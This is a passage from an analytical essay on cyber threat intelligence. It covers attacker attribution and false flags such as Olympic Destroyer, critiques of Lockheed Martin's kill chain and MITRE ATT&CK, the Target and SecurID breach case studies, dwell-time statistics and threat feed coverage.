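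Analysts could also check their own activity groups for links whose removal would split a cluster, which takes little effort. In the four-thread example, they would find the address that joins B and C. The check would not have helped with Winnti, because so many links run through that label that removing one changes little.

### Many names for one attacker

Security companies also give different names to what may be the same attacker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) lists four names for one alleged group of Russian military hackers: Sandworm Team, Telebots, Voodoo Bear and Iron Viking. A single company can also use several names for the same attacker. Mandiant gives provisional labels to activity it can't yet attribute, and these labels remain in earlier reports after it chooses a permanent name.

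The names differ partly because each company sees mainly its own customers' networks, and much of what it sees is private. As Roa and colleagues explain, one company may see a single attacker where another sees two or none. Two names may therefore refer to groups that only partly overlap. A table that treats the names as equivalent hides this, and an analyst who combines the two records may attribute one attacker's tools to another.

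Combining records can also be very useful. Roa and colleagues found that four names linked to six malware families belonged to a cluster of 81 names linked to 321 families. Someone who knew only the four names could use the cluster to learn of more than fifty times as many families. But wrongly merging records would also add many families, so the size of the gain doesn't show whether the match is right.

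Roa and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.92 between the number of names in a cluster and the number of reports about it. They suggest that attackers are given more names as more companies study them. This is plausible, but the method itself creates part of the correlation, because merging two clusters combines both their names and their reports.

Companies have started to match their names for attack groups directly. In June 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) announced that it was doing this with Microsoft, and says their analysts have settled the names of more than 80 adversaries. This should be more reliable than an outsider comparing published reports, since the analysts know the evidence behind each name. Microsoft says the companies are not trying to create a single naming standard, and that Google's Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 will also contribute. Roa and colleagues think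 the industry could agree on a standard in theory, but would struggle to adopt it while companies keep their evidence private.

### The Olympic Destroyer forgery

Attackers can also plant a false flag, which is evidence meant to make analysts blame somebody else. On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers that supported the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. One component, which erased files, seemed to come from Lazarus because its deletion code resembled code that Lazarus had used, though the security company Kaspersky considered this weak evidence.

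The "Rich header" looked much more convincing. Microsoft's programming tools add this hidden record to a Windows program, listing the tools that built it and how many parts each one produced. The header in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in a Lazarus program. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic false flag*, researchers preliminarily concluded from this match and other similarities that Lazarus was responsible. But the apparent motive and some of the methods didn't fit, so the researchers looked again.

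The researchers compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe. According to the header, the attackers had used Visual Studio 6, an old set of Microsoft tools. But the program referred to a Windows file that did not exist when those tools came out, and its start-up code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools, they got a completely different header. They concluded that the attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus program.

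Securelist also found another version of the file-erasing program, timestamped 10:42 on the day of the attack, less than two hours after the attack on Pyeongchang's hotels. This version no longer waited an hour before shutting computers down, and its header appeared genuine. The attackers were probably in a hurry and forgot to add the fake one.

In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this attack and others. The indictment is an accusation, not a conviction. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) says the GRU tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

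A rough calculation shows how forgery weakens evidence. Suppose 90 percent of Lazarus attacks contain a certain header, compared with 0.1 percent of attacks by others who aren't trying to imitate Lazarus. Finding the header multiplies the odds that Lazarus was responsible by 900. If one in fifty of the other attackers copies the header deliberately, about 2.1 percent of all attacks by others will contain it, and finding it multiplies the odds by only about 43. That is still fairly strong evidence, but several details that don't fit could outweigh it.

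A feature vector with fixed weights handles forged features badly. Analysts naturally give a high weight to a feature that few attackers share, but attackers who know this have more reason to copy such a feature. Checking whether the features agree with each other, as Kaspersky did, works better because a forger has to get all of them right.

### Software that names the attacker

Several recent studies measure how well behaviour or malware identifies a group. Bianco's pyramid puts an attacker's techniques at the top because they are hard to change, but different groups can use the same ones. Saha and colleagues found that only 34 percent of the groups in ATT&CK had used a technique that no other group there had used. Software was more distinctive, and 73 percent of groups had some of their own. In Malpedia, a database with about five times as many groups, the figure was 24 percent, mainly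 because little is known about the obscure groups. Even after Saha and colleagues combined both databases and added the techniques and exploited flaws described in the underlying reports, 64 percent of the groups had no unique behaviour.

This is strong evidence that most attackers can't be identified from a single technique. A combination of techniques might still identify them, since two common techniques may rarely occur together. An adversary process is such a combination, but Saha and colleagues did not test any.

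Software can also learn to recognise a group's malware from samples that analysts have already attributed. Many published systems assign every sample to one of the groups they were trained on, even when the malware comes from somebody else. Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, measured how this affects precision, using samples from 12 groups. When their standard model was trained on all 12, its precision was 91 percent, meaning that about nine in ten of its attributions were right. When they removed one group at a time from the training data but kept its samples in the test, average precision fell to 78 percent. When the missing group was Gorgon, which is thought to be based in Pakistan, precision fell to 54 percent, and the model assigned many of Gorgon's samples to two groups thought to be Russian.

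Williams and colleagues then built a system that can leave a sample unassigned. Each of its classifiers recognises one group. The system tries the most reliable classifiers first, and assigns no group if none is confident enough. One version had two classifiers for each group, one tuned for precision and the other to balance precision against the number of samples it recognises. On average, it left only 45 percent of the missing group's samples unassigned. A stricter version, which used only the classifiers tuned for precision, left 88 percent unassigned, though only 53 percent when the missing group was Gorgon. When all 12 groups were known, the stricter version made 87 percent fewer wrong attributions than the standard model, and 14 percent fewer correct ones. Avoiding the wrong attributions is worth losing some correct ones if a wrong name could lead a company to choose the wrong defence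 or a government to accuse the wrong country.

In the hardest test of the stricter version, the system knew 12 groups, and 60 unknown groups supplied 87 percent of the samples. It declined to name a group for 94 percent of the samples from unknown groups, and named one for 70 percent of the samples from known groups. Williams and colleagues report that 95 percent of the system's classifications were correct, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Out of 1,000 such samples, 870 would come from unknown groups, so even a 6 percent error rate on them would produce about 52 wrong attributions. The system would also name a group for 91 of the 130 samples from known groups. Even if all 91 were right, only 91 of 143 attributions, or about 64 percent, would be correct.

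*AURA* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to attribute attacks from written threat reports. In one test, given a report on APT28, it ranked APT29 first and APT28 second. It also ranked Kimsuky ahead of Lazarus when Lazarus was the right answer. Its accuracy was consistently higher when a correct second guess counted. A shortlist of two related groups may be almost as useful to a defender as one name, because such groups often share tools and targets, but it would be much less useful to a prosecutor.

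These systems learn from labels that people assigned, and the labels can be wrong. *APT-ClaritySet* (2025), a large collection of malware that merges different names for the same group, estimates that 96.4 percent of its group labels are correct. A few wrong labels may not matter much for a group with hundreds of samples, but some groups have only a few dozen. If analysts had labeled Olympic Destroyer as Lazarus malware, software trained on that label could have learned to treat the GRU's code as a sign of North Korean hackers.

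## How later frameworks changed the kill chain

Saha and colleagues could count how many groups use a technique because MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue gives each technique one name. The kill chain is much coarser, so two companies can both report that an intruder reached "actions on objectives" and mean different things. Practitioners have complained about the seven steps since at least 2013, and ATT&CK and several other models address most of their complaints.

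### Steps outside the defender's view

In *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, Engel (2014) argues that reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery only document what attackers do out of defenders' sight, so defenders can't directly address them. In *A Twist On The Cyber Kill Chain*, Laliberte (2016) removes only weaponization. He keeps reconnaissance because people can limit what they reveal about themselves online.

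Engel is wrong about delivery, because an emailed attachment has to pass through the company's own mail system, where Lockheed Martin stopped the PowerPoint zero-day in March 2009. Laliberte has a better case about weaponization. The course-of-action matrix lists network intrusion detection and prevention under that step, but these tools can only examine a file during delivery, once the attacker has sent it. Weaponization is still worth recording, because the attacker chose an encryption routine on a machine that Lockheed Martin could not see, and the same routine turned up in all three emails.

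MITRE's ATT&CK framework at first covered only what intruders do after breaking in. In 2017 MITRE published a separate catalogue of what they do beforehand, and in 2020 it merged this into ATT&CK under two headings, Reconnaissance and Resource Development. Resource Development includes renting servers and registering domain names, which the kill chain's seven steps leave out.

### Attacks without malware

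Engel mainly objects that the kill chain describes malware crossing a company's perimeter, the boundary between its network and the internet. An intruder who logs in remotely with a stolen password may send no file and install nothing, so the model's installation stage would not apply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fixating on the Kill Chain Model is Misleading* similarly objects that the model concentrates on what happens before an attacker crosses the perimeter.

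This is a fair description of the seven steps, and Mandiant had already reported in 2010 that intruders moved between machines with valid credentials. Engel also claims that the model harms security by encouraging companies to rely on firewalls and anti-virus software. He gives no example of a company that neglected its internal network because of the kill chain, and the 2011 matrix includes audit logs and decoy systems for the last step. He recommends buying a breach detection system that looks for changes in behaviour, and his own company worked in that field.

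ATT&CK treats the use of a real account as a separate technique, called Valid Accounts. In 2019, MITRE extended ATT&CK to cloud services, where an attacker may never access a machine the victim owns.

### Everything after the break-in

Engel points out that the first six steps take relatively little time, while the seventh can take months and involve thousands of small actions. The 2011 paper puts all of those actions in a single table row.

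Sean Malone, who simulated attacks on companies for the security firm FusionX, proposed a longer model in his 2016 talk, *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency*. It keeps the original seven steps for breaking in and adds two more chains. In the internal chain, the attacker explores the network and reaches the target systems. In the target manipulation chain, the attacker learns how those systems work and tampers with them, for instance to redirect pending bank transfers.

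| Chain | Stage | Malone's estimate of the time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Reconnaissance | 1 to 2 weeks or more |
| Internal | Exploitation | 2 days |
| Internal | Gaining higher privileges | 1 to 3 days |
| Internal | Lateral movement (spreading to other machines) | 4 hours |
| Target manipulation | Reconnaissance | 1 week to 3 months |
| Target manipulation | Exploitation | 1 hour |
| Target manipulation | Weaponization | 1 week to 3 months |
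| Target manipulation | Installation | 1 hour |
| Target manipulation | Execution | 1 second |

If the stages happen one after another, the internal chain takes about 10 to 19 days, and both chains together take from 24 days to more than six months. Malone considers a defence successful if the company can detect and remove the attacker before the attack is complete. By Mandiant's count, organisations now take about a dozen days to do this. A typical company might therefore stop someone who wants to tamper with its payment system, but it would have much less time to spare against someone who only wants to copy files. These time ranges are one practitioner's estimates, and an attacker who finds the files on the first machine needs hardly any time.

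Malone objects that ending the chain at step seven implies that the defender has already lost once an attacker gets inside. His extra stages give the defender more chances to act, for example by separating the payment system from the rest of the network. In *Leveraging The Kill Chain For Awesome*, Mason (2014) concedes that step seven is broad but reports that some teams divide it into smaller steps. Laliberte adds just one step, for lateral movement. Either change would suit a small security team that doesn't need sixteen stages.

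### Insiders

An employee who steals designs needs no exploit or backdoor. Patrick Reidy told the Black Hat security conference in 2013 that the kill chain is excellent for attacks but "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". His *Combating the Insider Threat at the FBI* proposes four different steps: recruitment or a tipping point, searching for the data, collecting it, and taking it out of the organization. Throughout, the insider may try to avoid attention by asking colleagues to find files, renaming them, or spreading downloads over several sessions.

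Mason replies that an insider also does reconnaissance, exploits weak controls, may install software and acts on an objective. These terms can be stretched to describe an insider, but most of the defences matched to them don't work well against one. Firewalls and anti-virus software look for activity that breaks a rule, and Reidy stresses that an insider often breaks none.

Reidy's data also show how hard it is to find insiders from computer records. The FBI compared a test group, drawn from 65 espionage cases and more than 200 badly behaved employees, with the rest of its users. Over 90 days, 21 percent of the test group moved unusual amounts of data more than once, compared with 12 percent of the others. In a company of 10,000 employees, including five spies who behaved like the test group, an alarm based on this pattern would flag about one spy and 1,200 innocent people. Reidy recommends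 putting deterrence ahead of detection, and combining computer logs with personnel records.

ATT&CK does not resolve this objection, because it concentrates on outsiders who break into networks. Some critics respond that every attacker becomes a kind of insider after stealing a password. Reidy rejects this, because an insider is somebody the organisation has chosen to trust. The distinction matters because an outsider with a stolen password usually has to search for the designs, while an engineer may already know where they are, and only the engineer has a personnel file.

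### Attacks that skip, repeat or reorder steps

Microsoft notes that attackers don't always go through every stage of the kill chain. An intruder who moves from one computer to another may repeat reconnaissance and exploitation on each. SecurityWeek's *Cyber Kill Chain Reimagined* reports that Tom Kellermann of the security company Carbon Black objected to the chain having a beginning and an end. He thought such a model had suited criminals who broke in, stole something and left, but was now out of date, and he proposed a "cognitive attack loop" instead.

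Kellermann's objection is weaker against campaign analysis than against a single diagram of the seven steps. Lockheed Martin's analysts compared successive chains because they expected the attacker to come back. But a single chain describes an intrusion poorly when the intruder repeats the same steps several times. In 2013, the Diamond Model's activity threads had already allowed attacks to branch and return to earlier phases, and MITRE went further by dropping the order of the steps entirely.

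### ATT&CK: goals, means and observed cases

In 2010 MITRE turned part of its corporate network into a laboratory. One team imitated known intruders while another tried to detect it, and the two teams needed common names for what intruders do. Researchers drew up the first version of ATT&CK, a list of such names, in September 2013 and released it publicly in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018).

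A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as credential access, which means getting passwords and similar secrets. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as extracting stored passwords from the operating system. A sub-technique is more specific and might name the part of the system that holds the passwords. A procedure is what a particular attacker did. For example, the Russian group APT28 might have used a particular scripting tool to read passwords from the memory of a Windows process. One procedure can involve several techniques.

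The current version, 20, came out on 13 October 2026. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives these totals for the part that covers company networks and cloud services:

| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 |
| Techniques | 227 |
| Sub-techniques | 479 |
| Groups | 178 |
| Pieces of software | 842 |
| Campaigns | 57 |
| Mitigations | 44 |

MITRE keeps separate lists for phones and industrial control systems, and has a related catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.

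MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that ATT&CK's tactics have no order and may not all occur in one intrusion, because an attacker's goals change along the way. The website's layout makes them look like a sequence, with Reconnaissance on the left and Impact on the right. The same technique can also serve several tactics, as when an intruder uses a legitimate account both to get into a network and to stay there.

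Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK between models like the kill chain, which are too general to show which actions to look for, and databases of individual exploits, which don't show what an attacker would use them for. A company can more easily test whether it would notice one ATT&CK technique, such as scheduling a program to run every night, than whether it would notice "installation", a kill chain stage that covers hundreds of possible changes to a computer. It can also look up which groups have used the technique and which records would reveal it.

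The catalogue also has to keep changing. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced that the tactic Defense Evasion had been split into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The split makes sense because hiding from a security program and switching it off are different goals. But a company that counted its defences by tactic can no longer compare this year's total directly with last year's. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) describes an earlier overhaul of the advice for defenders.

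Strom and colleagues warn that covering every technique is unrealistic and that many techniques should not trigger an alarm, though a long list tempts companies to treat it as a checklist. For example, administrators constantly run a command that displays a computer's network settings, and intruders run it too. An alarm each time would overwhelm the analysts, so it may be enough to keep a record. Covering one procedure also doesn't cover the whole technique, because an intruder can get the same settings another way. The section "Evidence on whether tracking campaigns improves defence" discusses how many techniques companies actually detect.

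The largest loss is sequence. If a report lists an attacker's techniques without their order, readers cannot tell which actions made later ones possible. Defenders need to know this to find a step that the attacker could not do without. The missing sequence also makes campaigns harder to track, since two groups may use the same techniques in quite different ways.

### Restoring the sequence

Attack Flow, which a MITRE research centre published in 2022, joins ATT&CK techniques into a graph in which each action leads to the actions it made possible. The graph can include conditions, such as whether a stolen password belongs to an administrator, with a different path for each answer. AND and OR nodes show whether an action needed all of the actions leading to it or just one of them.

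Attack Flow is close to the Diamond Model's activity thread, but each action in it already has a standard name, so software can compare flows from different companies. An activity thread records more about who attacked whom and through which machines. Both require somebody to work out which actions led to which, and that information often isn't in the public report of an attack.

In 2017, Paul Pols combined Lockheed Martin's steps with ATT&CK's tactics and put them back in order in the Unified Kill Chain. According to his conference profile, BSidesLV's *Paul Pols*, he worked with the Dutch security company Fox-IT and Leiden University, and developed the model in a master's thesis titled "Modeling Fancy Bear Attacks", after another name for APT28.

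| Part of the attack | Phases in the 2017 version |
|---|---|
| Getting a first foothold | Reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, social engineering, exploitation, persistence, defence evasion, command and control |
| Spreading through the network | Pivoting, discovery, privilege escalation, execution, credential access, lateral movement |
| Acting on the goal | Collection, exfiltration, target manipulation, objectives |

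Here "pivoting" means sending traffic through a compromised machine to reach others, which differs from an analyst's pivoting in the Diamond Model. Social engineering, or deceiving people, has its own phase, whereas Lockheed Martin counted it as a form of exploitation. The final phase, objectives, covers the larger purpose of the attack, such as influencing an election. Stealing files may be only a step toward that purpose.

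Pols built a first version from published models and then revised it against real cases, including attacks that Fox-IT's testers had carried out on clients and attacks attributed to APT28. The testers' cases were useful because Pols could learn what the attacker did at each point, including actions that a victim might have missed. In these cases attackers skipped phases, repeated them and changed their order. He therefore treated the sequence as typical but not compulsory, and advised defenders to concentrate on phases that occur often or that an attack requires.

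This version of the kill chain is easier to justify, but it loses some of the original's appeal because if an attacker can skip any of the 18 phases, blocking one no longer guarantees that the attack stops. The typical order of the phases also rests on only a small set of cases from one company and one Russian group.

### One cloud intrusion in four models

Suppose an attacker buys an engineer's password from a criminal and uses it to log in to the aerospace company's cloud storage. The attacker registers a phone as an extra way of confirming the engineer's identity, looks through the folders, and copies missile designs to an outside account. ATT&CK describes every one of these actions.

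| Attacker's action | Kill chain | ATT&CK | Unified Kill Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the password | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance: gathering identity information | Reconnaissance |
| Logs in | No clear step | Initial Access: Valid Accounts | No exact phase |
| Registers a phone | Installation, if a changed setting counts | Persistence: altering an account | Persistence |
| Looks through folders | Actions on objectives | Discovery: finding cloud storage | Discovery |
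| Copies the designs out | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration: transfer to another cloud account | Exfiltration |

The company has nothing to record under the kill chain's weaponization, delivery, or command and control steps. These gaps show that its email filters and anti-virus software had no chance to stop the attack. But the two most useful opportunities for detection, the login and the new phone, barely fit the steps they are assigned to.

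ATT&CK names all five actions and points the company to the records it needs. It does not show that the attacker needed the password before the login, or that the new phone would have kept the account usable after the theft. The Unified Kill Chain separates getting in from looking around and taking the files, but it has no phase for simply logging in, because its entry phases still centre on delivering something, deceiving somebody or exploiting a flaw.

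In the Diamond Model, the login is one event. The adversary is unknown, the capability is the use of a valid password, the infrastructure is the address the login came from and the cloud service, and the victim is the company, with the engineer's account as the asset. Listing the password as a resource prompts analysts to ask where it came from. If a criminal stole it along with other passwords, more accounts are at risk. Analysts can also search for other accounts used from the same address. The Diamond Model is the best of the four for finding related attacks, but it does not suggest a defence.

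Tracking the sequence of events would help here as well. Strom and colleagues note that use of a valid account rarely justifies an alarm without more context. Suppose that on a given day 2 percent of the company's 10,000 employees log in from a new address, 0.2 percent register a phone and 1 percent copy an unusual number of files. A separate alarm for each event would produce 320 alerts a day. If the events were independent, only 0.004 employees a day would do all three, or about one every 250 days. They aren't fully independent, because somebody who loses a phone while travelling may do all three, but an alarm for the whole sequence would still be far more useful than three separate alarms.

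### Hunting, emulation and sharing

Threat hunting means searching for intruders who have not set off an alarm. A hunter at the aerospace company might start with the technique of altering an account, work out what traces it would leave in the logs, and check every phone registered in the past month. ATT&CK supplies hundreds of such starting points. Mason uses the kill chain before the hunt begins. He lists the indicators that each security tool can detect at each step of the chain, combines the lists, and looks for gaps. He then repeats this for each attacker, because a company may be well prepared for one group but unable to detect another.

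In adversary emulation, testers attack a company using a particular group's techniques to show the company what it would detect or stop. Strom and colleagues distinguish this from red teaming, in which testers try to reach a goal unnoticed without copying any particular group. Emulation tests defenders fairly against known behaviour, but ATT&CK's profile of a group lists techniques from several operations without giving their order, so testers have to go back to the original reports or invent a plausible sequence. They also can't copy behaviour that nobody has reported, and Strom and colleagues estimate that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public.

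Companies exchange much of this information in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format that software can read. STIX has separate records for indicators, malware, campaigns and attack techniques, and others that link them. Lockheed Martin could have used it to tell other companies that an IP address had sent an email on 4 March 2009, that the email carried a particular backdoor, and that both belonged to one campaign. A recipient's software could then block the address and keep the reason for blocking it. The list of Russian-linked addresses that alarmed Burlington Electric shows why the reason matters.

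A STIX record can also include a field for its step in a kill chain, whether Lockheed Martin's or another. MITRE publishes ATT&CK in STIX and puts ATT&CK's tactics in this field, so they are labelled "kill chain phases" even though they have no order. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's ATT&CK change log lists STIX version 2.1 in the record for Turla, a Russian espionage group.

### How many defenders use them

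Mason reports that some of the most successful security teams use the kill chain, and he had seen it used among large American defence contractors. His article is sometimes cited for the claim that few organisations have adopted the model, which is the opposite of what he argues. His evidence does not, however, show that companies in general use it, only that well-funded ones do.

Critics also treat the kill chain as common practice. Infosecurity Magazine's 2017 article complains that most businesses rely on it, and Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, argues that it shapes how practitioners work today and how people describe security threats. Critics have some reason to exaggerate the influence of what they criticise, but so many would be unlikely to attack a model that hardly anyone used. People outside security teams have used the model too. In 2014, staff of a US Senate committee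 used its seven steps to explain how criminals had stolen customers' data from the retailer Target, and where the company could have stopped them.

MITRE (2026) says ATT&CK's users range from small organisations to the largest companies in the Fortune 500. This is weak evidence by itself, because MITRE runs the catalogue and benefits from its popularity. Better evidence comes from people who had no need to adopt it. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has published instructions for matching reports to ATT&CK techniques, and Pols built his model partly from ATT&CK's tactics.

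None of these sources counts users, so they can't show what share of companies uses either framework. But they do show that "limited adoption" is a poor description of the kill chain, at least among large organisations and people who write about security. How thoroughly companies use the frameworks is much less certain. One company may reconstruct every blocked email step by step, while another only adds ATT&CK labels to its alarms.

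## Evidence on whether tracking campaigns improves defence

The popularity of the kill chain and its successors is weak evidence that they make anyone safer. A better test would be to teach campaign tracking to a random half of a large group of similar companies, then compare how many in each half suffer a serious breach. Randomised trials like this are rare in security, partly because they need so many companies. If 2 percent of companies have a serious breach each year and tracking cuts this to 1 percent, researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference within a year.

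Breaches are hard to count. A company that starts tracking campaigns will probably find intrusions it used to miss, so its count could rise even as its defences improve. Comparing companies that track campaigns with companies that don't would also mislead, because those that do tend to be richer and to attract more determined attackers. The evidence therefore consists mostly of case histories and measurements of things that tracking depends on, such as how soon defenders notice an intruder.

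### Lockheed Martin and the stolen SecurID data

In 2011 intruders broke into RSA, a security company whose SecurID tokens generate short-lived codes that employees type along with a password. According to Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin*, they took the database of seeds, the secret values the tokens use to calculate their codes. They then broke into one of Lockheed Martin's suppliers and from there logged in to Lockheed Martin's network, posing as a legitimate user.

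Steve Adegbite, Lockheed Martin's director of cybersecurity, described the SecurID attack on the company at a conference in 2013. "We almost missed it," he says in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013), because the team first mistook the intruder for a new person in the department. But the intruder was collecting data in stages, and the data was unrelated to the real user's job. The team watched for a while to learn the intruder's methods, then shut the attack down. Adegbite says that no information was lost and credits the kill chain.

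Defences at the kill chain's last step seem to deserve most of the credit. The intruder set off alarms by behaving oddly, and a system for preventing data leaks refused access to users who had no valid reason for it, even if they were logged in. Adegbite says it helps to see attacks as campaigns, because some groups work at particular times of year and the company can plan its staffing around them. But he doesn't describe, in either report, analysts recognising this intruder from an earlier attempt, as they did with the emails of March 2009. The case is decent evidence for monitoring users after they log in, but much weaker evidence for tracking campaigns.

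The company's accounts are also hard to reconcile. In a statement of 28 May, Lockheed Martin (2011) said it detected an attack on 21 May "almost immediately", which doesn't sound like a near miss. Dark Reading mentions at least one other attempted attack around the same time, so the accounts may describe different intrusions.

Lockheed Martin tracked the intruder, but it also fixed the weakness. Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* reports that it replaced 45,000 tokens. There is also no clear comparison with other victims. eWeek's *Northrop Grumman, L-3 Communications Hacked via Cloned RSA SecurID Tokens* (2011) reports that attackers used cloned tokens against the contractor L-3, and that Northrop Grumman had shut down remote access to its network. Judging whether Lockheed Martin's methods made the difference would require knowing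 what these companies lost and how they defended themselves, and contractors seldom publish that information.

### Target's missed opportunities

The Target breach of 2013 also began with a supplier's credentials, but this time the thieves succeeded, taking about 40 million card numbers and personal details of up to 70 million customers. The supplier was Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that used Target's network for billing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) goes through the attack step by step.

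| Step | What the attackers probably did | What might have stopped them, according to the committee's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Found Target's suppliers through web searches | Publishing less about suppliers |
| Weaponization | Hid malware in a document | Real-time virus scanning at Fazio, whose free scanner did not offer it |
| Delivery | Emailed the document to Fazio, stole a password and logged in to Target's supplier system | Training Fazio's employees; asking suppliers for a second proof of identity |
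| Exploitation | Ran malware that copied card data from the memory of Target's tills | Acting on alerts, or letting security software delete the malware |
| Installation | Spread to internal servers, perhaps through a default account | Removing default accounts; allowing only approved programs to run |
| Command and control | Kept access from outside for over a month | Filtering outgoing connections; checking where suppliers' passwords were in use |
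| Actions on objectives | Sent 11 gigabytes of data out over two weeks | Allowing uploads only to approved servers |

The seven steps fit awkwardly because the attackers broke into two companies. The infections at Fazio and Target each had a delivery, an exploit and an installation, and the staff had to fit both into one chain. An activity thread from the Diamond Model would have given each victim its own column, linked by the stolen password.

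The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November. On 30 November they installed a program for moving the card data out, and Target's FireEye malware detection system raised an urgent alert, then another each time they updated the program. In the most damaging failure, the security team did not react to these alerts. It had also not allowed the system to delete malware automatically. The attackers began moving data out on 2 December, and Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice ten days later.

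Target appeared to be well defended. Its finance chief, John Mulligan, told Congress that it had firewalls, intrusion detection and data-loss prevention tools, and in September 2013 it had passed an audit against the card industry's security standard. A course-of-action matrix for Target would have had few gaps, which confirms that a filled cell shows only that an organisation has bought a tool.

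But the staff already knew the outcome of the attack when they analysed it. Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014) quotes Mulligan saying that the company was asking hard questions "with the benefit of hindsight". The staff relied on press reports and outside experts, because Target had not finished its own investigation. The experts disagreed even about how sophisticated the malware that infected the tills was. Someone at the security company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated", while a senior official at Homeland Security called it "incredibly sophisticated".

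The FireEye alert carried the generic name "malware.binary", and the staff concede that it could have looked like a false alarm if the system raised many of them. If one such alert in a thousand is a real theft and each takes an hour to check, an analyst would need about half a year to find the real one. Those hours would cost much less than the loss of 40 million card numbers, but Target had only two days to find the alert.

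The staff's advice about threat intelligence also relies partly on hindsight. They suggest that Target should have paid more attention to government and industry analyses, and cite an FBI notice about malware that reads card data from memory. But the FBI issued that notice on 17 January 2014, a month after Target announced the breach. Two warnings from Visa are better examples, because they described attacks on retailers using this kind of malware and came out in April and August 2013, before the breach.

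If an analyst had connected "malware.binary" with Visa's warnings, Target might have given the alert top priority. This is the most likely way that knowledge of other attacks could have helped the company. A rule that somebody must look at every urgent alert would also have worked, and it requires no knowledge of the attackers.

### How long intruders stay undetected

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends in a network before being detected. Mandiant has published the median for its own investigations for many years. Mandiant (2025) gives the figures for 2022 to 2024, and the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) adds the one for 2025. The 2015 figure comes from Briefly's summary, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), and the 2011 figure is the one Healey and Jain use.

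| Year of the investigations | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| 2011 | More than 400 days |
| 2015 | 146 days |
| 2022 | 16 days |
| 2023 | 10 days |
| 2024 | 11 days |
| 2025 | 14 days |

Better defence probably explains some of this improvement, but a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, so the attacker decides when the victim learns of the intrusion. Google Cloud (2025), Mandiant's parent company, split the 2024 figure by how the victim found out. The median was 5 days when the attacker told the victim, 10 when the victim noticed, and 26 when another outsider told them.

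More ransomware can therefore lower the median even if detection doesn't improve. Suppose that spies always go undetected for 120 days and ransomware gangs always announce themselves after 5. The median is then 120 days if 40 of 100 intrusions are ransomware, but 5 days if 60 are.

The recent rise in the median is also hard to interpret because the mix of cases changed, this time toward longer intrusions. Between 2024 and 2025, espionage groups doubled from 8 to 16 percent of the groups Mandiant observed, while financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 percent. Mandiant thinks the longer median probably reflects the number of cases involving espionage and North Koreans hired as remote IT workers. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days, still about four months. That figure is a better guide to persistent adversaries than the overall median of 14 days.

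Other companies' figures also depend heavily on the type of attack. The British security company Sophos (2025) reports medians of 4 days for ransomware and 11.5 days for other attacks in its 2024 incident response work.

How often victims detect an intrusion themselves may be a better measure. In 2025 they found the first evidence in 52 percent of Mandiant's cases, up from 43 percent a year earlier. Attackers notified the victim, as with a ransom note, in about 14 percent of cases in both years, so ransom notes can't explain the improvement. However, companies that hire Mandiant are not typical, and they could have improved for many reasons besides campaign tracking, such as better software on their computers.

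Long dwell times also cause victims to lose the records that campaign analysis needs. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs. Under that policy, a typical victim of the BRICKSTORM backdoor would have deleted the evidence of the break-in ten months before anyone looked for it.

Criminal groups now pass access to each other much faster. ToyMaker's victim had almost three weeks before Cactus appeared. The median time Mandiant reported for such hand-offs fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. Recognising the first group's malware therefore helps only defenders who can respond almost immediately.

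### What threat intelligence feeds contain

Most companies see too few attacks to build a useful history of their own, so many buy or download feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of IP addresses and 8 of file hashes over nearly eight months. It found that 73 percent of the addresses listed for scanning the internet appeared in only one feed, as did more than 97 percent of those listed for spam, malware, exploits or botnets (networks of hijacked computers). If the feeds gave a fairly complete picture of the same threats, they should have overlapped much more.

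The researchers also checked the scanning feeds against an independent record of traffic to a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact such addresses, so a machine that tries many of them is probably scanning. Over three months they counted 20.7 million scanners. All the scanning feeds combined listed less than 2 percent of these, and only about 10 percent of the scanners that had tried at least 10,000 addresses. Some feeds also listed addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox or Bing, which a company could not block without disrupting its own staff.

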